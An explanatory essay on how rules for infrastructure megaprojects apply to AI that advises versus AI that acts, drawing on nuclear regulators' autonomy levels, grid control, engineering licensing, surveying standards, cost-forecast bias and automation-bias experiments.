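# Regulating AI That Advises and AI That Acts in Infrastructure Megaprojects

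## What separates AI that advises from AI that acts?

An infrastructure megaproject is a very large project, typically costing a billion dollars or more and involving many public and private parties. Hydroelectric dams, nuclear power stations and large public transport lines are the most common kinds. The cost threshold varies. The US Federal Highway Administration used $1 billion until a 2005 law introduced the label "major project" and lowered the figure to $500 million. A megaproject has two phases. In the construction phase, planners, engineers, funders and contractors plan and build the asset. In the use phase, which can last for generations, people operate, repair and alter the asset, travel on it or draw power from it.

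*Proposing the foundations of scAInce* (Kassens-Noor et al., 2022) defines an artificial intelligence (AI) megaproject as an enduring merger of AI software with the planning, design, construction and management of large infrastructure. This definition covers both a program that estimates the cost of a rail tunnel and a program that drives trains through it. The cost estimate has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas the driving program's output moves a train.

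The first program is decision support, meaning AI that gives information to a person, who then decides. The second is autonomous AI, meaning AI whose output takes effect without a person deciding on that action. "Autonomous" here refers only to the absence of that decision and doesn't imply a human-like will.

### The argument of Hintze and Dunn

In *Whose Interests Will AI Serve?* (2022), an article on AI and sustainability in megaprojects, Arend Hintze and Peter Dunn argued that existing institutions for human decision-makers largely cover AI that advises, but that AI acting on its own raises new problems for regulation.

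They start from the complaint that studies of megaprojects tend to stop when construction does, and use a freeway as their example. Planners identify the need for a road, engineers specify it, and a public process considers its effects on communities and the environment. After approval and funding, contractors build it. These decisions are slow and few, and the institutions that make them must follow rules on environmental review and public comment. Once the road opens, thousands of drivers use it every day. The drivers did not choose where the road went, but they choose when to travel, how fast to drive and when to change lanes, all without public hearings.

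Hintze and Dunn infer from this contrast where AI will advise and where it will act. Decisions about routes or budgets are large, rare and political, so they are poor candidates for full automation. Their rarity is also a technical obstacle, because a learning system needs many rounds of trial and feedback. Without them, developers have to train it on simulations or historical records, which may be biased. Daily operation involves thousands of decisions that resemble one another, and individuals make most of them.

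AI tools for megaprojects can help with site selection, design, cost estimates and schedules. Decision-makers weigh their output alongside surveys, traffic models and engineering studies, and Hintze and Dunn see it as the same kind of input. This matters particularly for sustainability, which has no single measure. Someone has to balance environment, economy and equity, and people already do that in public through the existing planning process.

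AI that acts in daily operation goes through no such process. Hintze and Dunn describe a self-driving car approaching merging traffic. It can slow down to let another car in ahead, or speed up so that the other car merges behind. The other driver may find the move "nice" or "rude", but it is hard to say who chose it. The move came from some mixture of programming, training data and sensor readings, and the engineers could not have foreseen every such encounter. Hintze and Dunn conclude that regulation has to cover both the objective function, the measure that developers build or train a system to maximise or minimise, and the system's behaviour once it is running among other agents.

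They grant that biased data and opaque models cause problems in decision support, and that a prediction exerts a kind of control even when a human makes the final decision. They also call the technical details of their examples speculative.

The link they draw between phase and role is looser than the freeway example suggests. One of their examples is a wind forecast that an energy manager reads before deciding how to run a grid, which is advice in the use phase. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, offers a finer division for nuclear plants, based on the control loop, which consists of the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. Maintenance planning goes on throughout a plant's working life but lies outside the loop, so engineers have time to examine what an AI tool proposes. Software that searches old event reports for those engineers raises little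 regulatory concern, in Bye's view. If the plant connected the same software to the control room to give operators live advice, regulatory concerns would apply, even though only the connection and the time available for checking would have changed, not the phase of the project.

### Degrees of autonomy on a power grid

There are also degrees between advising and acting. In 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants and materials, set out a five-level scale. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* distinguishes the levels because systems at higher levels rely less on human intervention or oversight, and so may call for more scrutiny.

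The table applies each of the NRC's levels to the same decision, which makes them easier to tell apart. A wind farm is producing more power than nearby customers need. The surplus can charge a battery, which wastes some of it, or go to the wider grid, where the price may be low. The quoted words are the NRC's, and the times are rough orders of magnitude for this example.

| NRC level | What the AI does | Who or what selects the action | Who can stop it | Time to do so |
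|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI Not Used" | Nothing | The operator | The operator | Minutes to hours |
| 1, "Insight": "Human decision-making assisted by a machine" | Forecasts wind and demand for each hour | The operator | The operator, who can disregard the forecast | Hours |
| 2, "Collaboration": "Human decision-making augmented by a machine" | Recommends when to charge the battery, and by how much | The operator, who vets the recommendation and carries it out | The operator, by doing nothing | Minutes to hours |
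| 3, "Operation": "Machine decision-making supervised by a human" | Charges and discharges the battery while the operator watches | The AI | The operator, by overriding it | Seconds to minutes, often after the action has begun |
| 4, "Fully Autonomous": "Machine decision-making with no human intervention" | Runs the battery and adapts to conditions with nobody watching | The AI | Nobody in normal running; staff could disconnect it later | None before the action |

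A human decides at both Level 1 and Level 2, but Level 1 is for uses that, in the NRC's wording, "would not affect plant safety/security and control", while Level 2 is for recommendations that could. Bradley Fox of the software company NuclearN.ai objected to the word "could" at a public meeting on the draft. Fox warned that an inspector might read it to cover almost anything, even a search algorithm, according to the NRC's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Public Comment Table*. The NRC replied that the levels were notional and might evolve, and that it could not yet say which applications would need approval. Even the wind forecast, a Level 1 tool, can affect control of the grid, because the operator may let the battery run down before an evening peak if the forecast is too optimistic.

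In September 2024 the NRC and its counterparts in Britain and Canada, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. It separates the two measures, placing the significance of a failure on one axis and the amount of autonomy on the other. The autonomy axis has two groups: Levels 1 and 2, and Levels 3 and 4. Where a failure could be serious, the groups differ in whether a person can verify the output before it takes effect. In the more autonomous group, verification may be technically possible, but not within a reasonable time.

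Whether a person can vet each action is a more useful test than whether a human is somewhere in the system. Grid control software can send generators a new instruction every four seconds. If a Level 3 system ran a battery at that pace, the supervisor could halt the whole sequence but could hardly vet each instruction before the next one went out. The supervisor would have little more control over any single action than someone who was absent.

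At Level 2, operators have time to consider the AI's advice before they act. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools to be introduced in the control room of a company that runs high-voltage lines. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for lines that may overload and offers operators several plans, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves.

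Leyli-abadi and colleagues divide control of power, rail and air traffic into three modes: full human control, full AI control, and a joint mode in which the operator and the AI can act in parallel and have to keep track of who is doing what. The joint mode fits badly on the NRC's scale. Their scheme also requires a system under full AI control to fall back to a lower level of automation when a fault occurs. A level on such a scale therefore describes one function at one time. A battery controller could run at Level 4 overnight and at Level 2 during a storm, so a regulator who classified it once, at purchase, would have the wrong level for part of every year.

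A tool with low autonomy can still be unsafe. The CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbines and identifies work that the plant could skip. The system doesn't operate any controls, but less maintenance could lead to more unplanned turbine shutdowns, which would trip the reactor and put extra demands on its safety systems.

### Intelligence, fixed automation and learning

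*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is separate from capability, though people often assume that a highly capable system is autonomous. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through other systems. The paper defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which developers design it to run without its user's involvement. It sorts agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent equipped only with a calculator has high autonomy if it works through calculations in the background unsupervised.

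A utility could connect the same model to an operator's screen or directly to a grid battery, and the model would be equally capable either way. If Feng and colleagues are right, autonomy is a design choice, and a regulator can ask who made it and why before the system goes live. A technology's name doesn't show how much autonomy it has. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* web page announced in October 2026 that, following an executive order, the agency was replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its communications. The new term covers the same technologies and systems as the old one, including maintenance forecasts.

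Fixed automation is harder to distinguish from autonomy, because it too acts without anyone's approval. A thermostat switches on the heating below a set temperature. Power grids use much faster devices of the same kind. Britain's grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), pays for batteries to respond when a fault unbalances supply and demand and moves the grid's frequency away from 50 hertz. NESO's *The partnerships keeping Great Britain's energy secure* puts the response time of this service, Dynamic Containment, at under a second. EDF, the energy company, describes a failure of the Viking Link cable from Denmark while it was carrying 1,400 megawatts. The flow fell to 700 megawatts at once and to zero a second later. Batteries under a related contract responded within that first second, too quickly for an operator to have approved the response.

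Yet anyone can work out in advance what such a battery will do. NESO specifies the response as a fixed curve:

- The battery does nothing while the frequency stays within 0.015 hertz of its target.
- Beyond that, output rises in a straight line to 5 per cent of the contracted amount at a deviation of 0.2 hertz.
- It then climbs more steeply, again in a straight line, to 100 per cent at 0.5 hertz.

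At a deviation of 0.35 hertz, halfway along the steep part of the curve, the battery's response is always 52.5 per cent. If a trained neural network replaced the curve, the battery might be just as fast, but an engineer could no longer read its response off a graph.

The NRC distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system takes a specific action under rules that people wrote beforehand, as when a reactor protection system acts because a measurement has passed a set limit. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. Ross Moore of the reactor company Oklo asked whether Level 4 conflated the two, since a machine can operate without human intervention or AI. The NRC agreed that automation and AI are different and replied that Level 4 refers only to AI.

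In the 2024 paper, the CNSC, ONR and NRC instead define autonomy as the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment, and they accept that a system might have it without AI. The two definitions can classify the same device differently. Bye mentions a machine-learning controller that kept the liquid in a chemical-industry tank at the right level, a job for which engineers could not use a PID controller (a standard device that computes its correction from the size, duration and rate of change of an error). The machine-learning controller is autonomous under the 2023 definition because training shaped what it did, but the 2024 definition hardly applies if it operates only in conditions its engineers tested. Bye thinks a trained controller can be trusted, and comes close to being an ordinary component, when engineers confine it to a few inputs and outputs,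 test it for that use and keep separate safety systems behind it.

Whether a system learns during use is separate from whether it advises or acts. Hintze and Dunn point out that developers usually finish training a system before they deploy it. Reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and feedback, works poorly when the rules of its environment change or when other learning systems are acting there. A battery controller whose training ended last year still acts on today's wind, and can meet weather unlike anything in its training data. A forecasting model that engineers retrain every night still only advises. The NRC's description of Level 4 is slightly ambiguous on this point because it includes "intelligent adaptation", which could mean adjusting the battery to the weather or changing the model itself.

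### Two claims

Hintze and Dunn make two claims, and either could be false even if the other is true. One is that existing rules cover AI that advises, which depends on whether the people who receive the advice still exercise judgement and whether their legal and professional duties extend to the tools they rely on.

Hintze and Dunn also claim that existing rules do not cover AI that acts. Engineers and regulators have long dealt with machines that act before anyone can approve, from reactor protection systems to batteries that respond to grid frequency along a fixed curve, and the NRC reported in 2024 that its framework was generally sufficient for AI, with some targeted gaps. If regulators can extend such rules to trained models, Hintze and Dunn have overstated the novelty, but their claim holds if the rules work only because an engineer can say beforehand what the machine will do.

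## How do existing rules handle AI advice in planning and building?

Suppose a public authority wants to build a rail tunnel under a city, and an AI model trained on earlier projects predicts that it will cost £2 billion and open in eight years. The forecast is decision support. Officials approve the project partly because of it, residents comment on alternatives that it made look cheap or expensive, and a contract manager may use an updated version years later to price a delay.

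The table follows the forecast through six steps. For each step, it draws on the country where the duties are easiest to see, which is Britain for approval, procurement and the contract, and the United States for environmental review, the courts and engineering licences. Most steps have some counterpart in the other country, though Britain has no general rule reserving engineering work for licence holders.

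| Step | Who decides | What goes on record | Who can challenge it | If the forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business case and stage reviews | A senior official answerable for the money, and ministers | The business case, reviewers' reports and the official's assessment | The Treasury, auditors and Parliament | The project gets more money, shrinks or stops |
| Environmental review | The lead federal agency | The impact statement and the agency's reasons | Residents and other agencies, through comments | A higher cost alone rarely reopens the review |
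| Court review | A judge | The agency's file and the judgment | People whom the project would harm, if they sue in time | The judge may send the decision back, but only for faults in what the agency knew and did at the time |
| Procurement | The authority buying the work | An assessment of the bids | Losing bidders | A good bid may lose, and a lawsuit can hold up the award |
| Contract administration | The project manager named in the contract | Quotations and assessments | The contractor or the client, before an adjudicator | The agreed price change usually stands |
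| Signature | The licensed engineer in responsible charge | Sealed documents and the work behind them | Anyone who complains to the licensing board | The board can discipline an engineer who lacked control of the work, but not one who was merely unlucky |

### From business case to building site

In Britain, the top civil servant in the department funding a major project is the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the money. Before the project goes ahead, the accounting officer assesses whether the spending is lawful, proper, feasible and good value. If it fails any of these tests, a minister who still wants the project has to direct the accounting officer in writing to proceed.

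The people who review the business case already expect its cost estimate to be too low. The *Green Book*, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, has told departments since 2003 to add an explicit allowance for optimism. For unusual civil engineering projects, the allowance in the Treasury's supplementary guidance starts at 66 per cent of the capital cost, and departments can reduce it as they show they have dealt with particular risks. The full allowance would raise the tunnel's estimated cost from £2 billion to £3.32 billion.

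Whether to add an allowance for overruns to an AI model's cost forecast depends on the data the developers used to train the model. If they used the final costs of past tunnels, the forecast already includes the usual overrun, and the allowance would count it twice. If they used approved budgets, the forecast will underestimate costs about as much as those budgets did, so the allowance is still needed. A reviewer can't tell from a £2 billion forecast which data the developers used, and has to ask them.

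In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before it funds or approves a project with significant effects. The agency has to compare alternatives that are "technically and economically feasible", so cost estimates can affect which alternatives it considers. If an AI overestimates the cost of a second route, the agency may drop that route before anyone has studied its noise or its effect on groundwater.

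The notice that opens the process must ask the public for comments on alternatives, impacts and relevant studies. A resident can object that the estimate for the second route is too high, but will struggle to say why if the agency publishes the number without the model's inputs or past accuracy. Under amendments from 2023, the agency must use reliable data. If the project's sponsor drafts the statement, the agency must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for its contents, whether or not the sponsor's consultants used a language model to write it.

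Opponents can then sue, and for highway and public transport projects they have 150 days from the official notice of the decision to do so. Judges decide whether the agency acted arbitrarily, given the file it had, rather than making their own forecast. They have decades of experience reviewing models. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), a case about leaded petrol, the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may rely on a model if it explains the assumptions and methodology and can defend them if challenged. An agency could find this difficult if it bought the tunnel forecast from a vendor who treats the model as a trade secret.

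Courts have overturned approvals because of flawed numbers, at least temporarily. In *Hughes River Watershed Conservancy v. Glickman* (1996), an appeals court sent back the approval of a dam in West Virginia because the agencies had counted all its visitors as a benefit, without subtracting those who would otherwise have gone to existing lakes and parks. The agencies ordered a new study, approved the dam again and won the second lawsuit. Such challenges have since become harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about an 88-mile railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on environmental reviews. A flaw in a review need not undo an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without it.

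When bids for the tunnel arrive, the authority can use the forecast to judge whether a price is credible. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets the authority disregard an abnormally low bid, but only after telling the bidder and giving it a chance to show that it could do the work at that price. This chance matters if the forecast is too high, because an efficient bidder's price would then look unrealistically low. If a losing bidder sues during the standstill period, normally eight working days, the authority cannot sign the contract until the claim ends or a court allows it.

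Once the contract is signed, the forecast has more direct financial consequences. Many British infrastructure projects use NEC4, a standard contract under which a project manager appointed by the client prices unexpected events. If the tunnellers hit harder rock than the contract allowed for, the contractor submits a quotation for the extra cost and time. The project manager has two weeks to accept it, ask for a new one or announce their own assessment. If the project manager doesn't reply, the contractor can send a reminder, and if there is still no reply after two more weeks, the quotation counts as accepted.

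Both sides could use AI to prepare these figures. Once the project manager has put an assessment into effect, it stands even if the rock turns out to be softer than forecast. The main exception is when an event was so uncertain that the project manager stated assumptions in advance. If one of those assumptions proves wrong, the price is reassessed. An overconfident forecast can therefore do lasting harm, because it hides the uncertainty that would have led a careful project manager to state assumptions.

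A project manager who simply adopts the client's AI-generated payment figure risks a complaint of bias. In *Costain v Bechtel* (2005), a dispute over the Channel Tunnel Rail Link, an English judge thought it properly arguable that a project manager must be impartial between client and contractor when assessing payments. Either side can challenge the figure before an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The 2017 Red Book, a standard contract for international projects from the engineering federation FIDIC, explicitly requires a firm acting as the contract's engineer to appoint a natural person to exercise the engineer's authority.

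### The engineer's signature

American engineers may sign and seal a document only if they were in responsible charge of the work. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of US licensing boards, publishes a *Model Law* as a template for state legislatures. The 2023 edition defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision". According to Samsami's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* (2026), the 2025 edition defines it as full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, including the ability to answer questions about the decisions made. Neither definition mentions AI. Samsami argues that American rules restrict AI only indirectly, through the duties they place on qualified people. An engineer who can't explain a decision because it came from an AI tool may be in breach of licensing law, even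 though there is no rule on AI.

Whether the tunnel forecast counts as engineering is less clear. Samsami imagines a contractor that buys five AI agents from one supplier for a bridge repair programme. The agents check specifications, rate the bridge's condition, allocate crews, monitor site safety, and forecast cost and schedule. Samsami then looks for the European and American rules that apply to each. Only the forecasting agent triggers no obligation under any of the laws reviewed.

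Engineering rules may cover an AI forecast, depending on how the authority uses it. NCEES's definition of engineering includes planning and studies that could affect public health, safety or welfare. The California Code of Regulations lists "economics of alternate solutions" and environmental considerations among the subjects on which an engineer in responsible charge could face questions. If the authority uses the forecast to choose between two tunnelling methods, a California engineer who signs the design should be able to discuss it, but probably no engineer has to if the authority uses it only to decide how much to borrow.

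Existing rules also don't settle how much an engineer must do to the AI's output. In California, it is enough to show that the engineer "made, or reviewed and approved" the decisions and knew the project well enough to do so. *Responsible Charge*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers, is stricter. It requires the engineer to be active from conception to completion, and reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them doesn't count. This standard is hard to apply to AI, which can deliver a finished design in minutes. An engineer who set the inputs, rejected early versions and changed the method can reasonably claim to have been involved, but one who first looked at the design when it was finished cannot.

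State boards have started to say what they expect:

- **North Carolina** has the most demanding text. In *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the state's licensing board tells engineers to oversee all the data that goes into an AI tool, keep records of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.
- **Texas** treats AI as a tool like any other. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors advised that no state engineering law or board rule directly bans it.
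- **Idaho** has only passed on national guidance. NCEES's members adopted a position statement on AI in August 2025, as NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reported. It asks for independent checks of AI output before use and calls on the boards to write rules of their own. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) sent the statement to licensees with a note that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

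North Carolina's requirement to reproduce the output works well for a beam calculation but badly for the tunnel forecast. If the model learned from thousands of old schedules, no engineer can recompute its answer by hand. The engineer could compare the forecast with a conventional estimate, but that wouldn't reproduce it. Read strictly, the guideline would rule out the forecasts that are useful because people couldn't have made them unaided.

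Professional societies have also taken positions, which have moral weight but are not law. *Policy Statement 573* (2024), from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), holds that AI cannot replace the judgement of a licensed engineer and "cannot be held accountable". It says civil engineers should keep responsibility for planning, design, building, operations and maintenance, which would include the years after the tunnel opens. The people who built the tunnel model currently need no licence to sell it, but NSPE would hold anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety to the standards of an engineering licence, not just the person who signs.

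### Bridge inspectors and surveyors

eCFR's *Inspection procedures*, the US federal regulation on highway bridge inspections, requires at least one qualified team leader to be at the bridge and actively participate at all times during most kinds of inspection, including routine ones. The inspection report must identify that team leader as responsible. Someone other than the original author must check the quality of reports and calculations. If an inspection leads to the closure of a bridge on the National Highway System, the federal authorities must be notified within 24 hours.

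Inspectors may use listed advanced technologies where these are the only practical way to reach part of a bridge or determine its condition. Samsami searched the regulation and found no mention of AI, automated inspection or drones. So a state could have software rate photographs of cracks, provided that the team leader was present and took part in the inspection. This doesn't guarantee good judgement, but the team leader can at least compare the software's rating with the steel. Nobody can check a forecast of a tunnel's cost this way before the tunnel is built, which is one reason to ask for more documentation for forecasts than for crack ratings.

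Since 9 March 2026, members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) worldwide have had to follow *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), by Pullinger and Rowlands. It covers any AI output with a material impact on a surveying service. RICS members include quantity surveyors, who estimate and manage construction costs, so an AI cost forecast would clearly qualify.

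A surveying firm that wanted to use the tunnel model would first have to put written questions to the supplier, including about the accuracy and gaps of the training data and the supplier's liability. If the supplier refuses to answer, the firm may record the missing information as a risk and carry on. The firm must also assess in writing whether AI is the right tool for the job, enter the system in a register, review its risks at least every quarter, and tell the client in advance when and why it will use AI.

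RICS standards require a written assessment of whether an AI forecast is reliable. It must state the assumptions, the main concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and whether the firm can reasonably use the forecast for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the assessment and accept responsibility for the forecast's use. If the assessment concludes that the firm can't reasonably use the forecast, the client must also be told in writing. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases and expects that courts probably will too.

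This standard is the only AI-specific rule here that directly applies to the tunnel forecast, but it has two limits. It binds only RICS members and regulated firms, so an authority whose own data team runs the model may fall outside it. Its requirements are also looser when the software produces a lot of output. If the software updates predictions for thousands of construction activities every night, the firm need not write a decision on each one. Instead, it checks random samples "at regular intervals". The standard doesn't specify how large or frequent these samples should be. Samsami would call that inadequate, on the view that a firm can claim effective human oversight only if it states how much output the software produces and how much its reviewers can check.

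### How much of this advice is in use

Surveys show that AI use is rising but differ on how widespread it is. The Associated General Contractors of America's *Dampened Expectations* (2026) reports on a survey, conducted with the software company Sage, in which 61 per cent of construction firms used AI or planned to invest more in it, up from 44 per cent a year earlier. Because that figure includes firms that only plan to use AI, the breakdown by task is more informative. It shows that 45 per cent of firms use AI for office work, 23 per cent for estimating and 20 per cent for design or preconstruction. The survey covered 951 firms and ran from 4 November to 15 December 2025, according to Global Construction Review's *Sinking expectations*.

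In RICS's *Artificial intelligence in construction report* (2025), about 45 per cent of respondents reported no AI use in their organisations, 34 per cent reported early pilots and just under 12 per cent reported regular use in specific processes. Less than 1 per cent had embedded AI across the organisation. A year later, *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) found 39 per cent piloting AI and 19 per cent using it regularly, with full integration still below 1 per cent.

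Another survey, by the Association for Project Management, put AI use in construction projects at 75 per cent, up from 15 per cent two years before (*AI Adoption in Construction Projects Surges*, Plant & Civil Engineer). Among users who had seen a benefit, 52 per cent named risk analysis and forecasting. The survey doesn't necessarily conflict with RICS's figures, because a firm could count as using AI if one person had tried a chatbot.

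Few firms are closely aligned with the RICS standard. In Storey and colleagues' survey, 43 per cent of construction respondents said their organisations were not aligned with it, and 14 per cent reported strong or full alignment. The survey dates from the quarter in which the standard took effect, so some lag is to be expected. Still, more of the non-aligned had never heard of the standard than knew of it and fell short. One respondent worried that newly qualified colleagues were "blindly trusting" AI, a form of automation bias that would mean people sign off AI output with little scrutiny.

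There is more evidence that projects use AI advice than that it improves their results. In 2020, Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, tried forecasting software from the London company nPlan on two large projects. nPlan trains its model on the planned and actual timings of past projects, then uses it to find the activities in a new schedule that are most likely to run late. The partners estimated that earlier warnings could have saved up to £30 million on one of the projects, the Great Western Main Line, but this figure is not a measured reduction in cost.

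*RAG vs. Long Context* (Phan, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models answered questions about American environmental impact statements. The models did better when a search tool first picked out the relevant passages than when they received the whole document, and they handled closed questions better than problem-solving ones. Today's models are far stronger, so the scores are out of date. But an agency that wants to explain its decision to a judge still has a reason to prefer the search tool, because it shows which passages an answer came from.

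### The record without AI

This supports the claim that existing rules cover AI that advises, with a few gaps around the forecast itself. The obvious objection is that people have made bad forecasts under these same rules for decades.

The best-known evidence comes from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl. The paper compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth about $90 billion, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45 per cent for rail, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20 per cent for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. In a 2005 study by the same researchers, rail projects attracted on average about half the passengers predicted.

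Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that strategic misrepresentation, or lying, explains cost underestimates better than honest error does. If the mistakes were honest, one would expect more overestimates and would expect planners to learn. Promoters compete for money, and the project that looks cheapest on paper has the best chance of getting it.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute this in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They argue that overruns look much larger when measured from an early estimate than from the signed contract, and that projects change a great deal in between. This is a fair point about blame, but it is less relevant to the quality of the decision to build, because officials and the public make that decision using the early estimate.

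A process can have a responsible official, public comment, judicial review and a licensed engineer, and still approve a project based on an estimate of two-thirds of its real cost. The rules cover AI advice in the sense that they establish who answers for the decision, which is useful but doesn't make the decision a good one. AI advice might improve these decisions, since the people it advises have such a poor record.

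A simple statistical remedy already exists, which Flyvbjerg calls reference class forecasting. The forecaster looks at how far similar projects overran and adds that amount to the estimate, rather than relying on the details of one project. Flyvbjerg and the consultants COWI calculated the additions for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004. For a 50 per cent chance of staying within budget, a rail project needs 40 per cent added, and a bridge or tunnel 23 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance, the figures are 57 and 55 per cent.

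A rail tunnel could be classed as either a rail project or a tunnel. If the £2 billion were a conventional estimate, the even-odds budget would be £2.8 billion as a rail project and £2.46 billion as a tunnel. The £340 million difference comes only from the choice of class. The cautious budgets would be nearly the same, at £3.14 billion and £3.1 billion. A machine-learning model could give a better estimate than either class by weighing ground conditions, length, contract type and many other factors together.

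Whether an AI model corrects the optimism bias in cost estimates depends first on what it was trained to predict. A model trained to predict the actual costs of past projects learns that rail projects typically cost around 1.4 times their estimates, so it corrects the bias without a separate adjustment. If the model was instead trained to predict the estimates, perhaps because the authority kept its budgets but lost its final accounts, it reproduces the planners' optimism.

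Even the first model can be trained only on projects that went ahead, because the others have no actual cost. If low estimates win approval more often, as Flyvbjerg argues, then finished projects overran by more than a random set of proposals would have. The model would then add too much to an honest estimate and too little to a dishonest one. Promoters could also learn how much the model usually adds and lower their figures to compensate.

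The dispute about error and lying therefore matters a good deal for AI. A forecast based on other people's projects will probably help planners who are honestly too optimistic, and they should welcome it. But a promoter who wants a low number can rerun the tunnel model in minutes with softer rock, fewer stations or a faster tunnelling rate, and repeat this until the result fits the budget. The business case would then include one AI forecast, with its assumptions properly recorded and a named person responsible for it, but omit the discarded runs. North Carolina's rule on keeping inputs and outputs might expose this if the board applied it to discarded runs and the forecast counted as engineering.

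## Does a person who follows AI advice still decide?

The rules for AI advice all assume that somebody reads the output, thinks about it and could decide otherwise. But an accounting officer who approves a forecast unread, or an engineer in responsible charge who seals a finished design after a quick look, leaves much the same paperwork as a careful colleague. Whether existing rules cover AI advice in practice therefore depends partly on how people respond to it, especially when it is wrong.

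### How automation bias works

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it independently. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose an AI tool screens the safety file for a dam. A reviewer who approves a faulty calculation because the tool passed it makes an error of commission. If the reviewer misses a mistake after skipping a chapter in which the tool flagged nothing, that is an error of omission.

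*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how the bias could grow in nuclear safety review, where one assessment can take months. Reviewers who have repeatedly seen a tool be right stop looking at the underlying evidence. Once the tool has framed a problem, they search less widely for other explanations. Adding colleagues doesn't necessarily help, because each may assume that another has checked. In one set of experiments, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had missed.

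*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports mixed evidence that time pressure worsens automation bias, so slow work may not be safer than work in a control room. Stein thinks deliberation helps in some ways, since several people review the file and have to write down their reasons, but it also gives careless habits longer to form.

The bias is stronger when checking takes effort, and people are less likely to check complex output, as Samsami notes from earlier reviews. Most checks find no error, so a reviewer can usually skip one without consequence, and better advice makes each check even less rewarding. If a proper check takes four minutes and the AI is wrong once in 20 times, a reviewer finds one error per 80 minutes of checking, on average. If the AI improves until it is wrong once in 100 times, finding one error takes 400 minutes, which is most of a shift.

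Explanations can make overreliance on AI advice worse, because a plausible reason encourages people to accept the answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, an alert that a cable is overloaded is easy to check if it comes with the meter reading, but a forecast that a tunnel will take eight years to build is hard to check however well the software explains it.

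### What people do with wrong advice

The largest recent experiment involved a task much like document review on a megaproject. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

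People who had to supply the right figure let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others). The extra effort made them more inclined to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In a safety review, accepting a bad calculation is the more serious mistake because it can lead to an accident, while wrongly questioning a sound one wastes an hour.

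Whether participants caught an error depended more on the kind of error than on their effort. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, which suggests that many were trying but couldn't spot the errors. If an engineer lacks the knowledge to check a model's output, telling them to take more care won't provide it.

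A second experiment is closer to a control room. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked students to steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision, with help from an automated aid. The aid recommended the right direction in 28 of the 32 scenarios that needed a turn, and the students knew it was imperfect. In the second of two versions of the experiment, they followed 75.3 per cent of the correct advice and 56.6 per cent of the wrong advice. Half the students also saw how confident the aid was, which didn't help.

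If the students turned the other way whenever they ignored the advice, they chose the right direction about 71 per cent of the time, while the aid alone would have been right 87.5 per cent of the time. The students were still deciding, since they rejected a quarter of the good advice, but their decisions made the outcome worse.

Advice can also improve people's decisions while making them worse at checking the information they rely on. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, half with a recommendation and half without. With recommendations, the students chose faster and more accurately, but they were worse at telling whether the information on the system's display was correct. An employer who measured only speed and accuracy would miss this problem.

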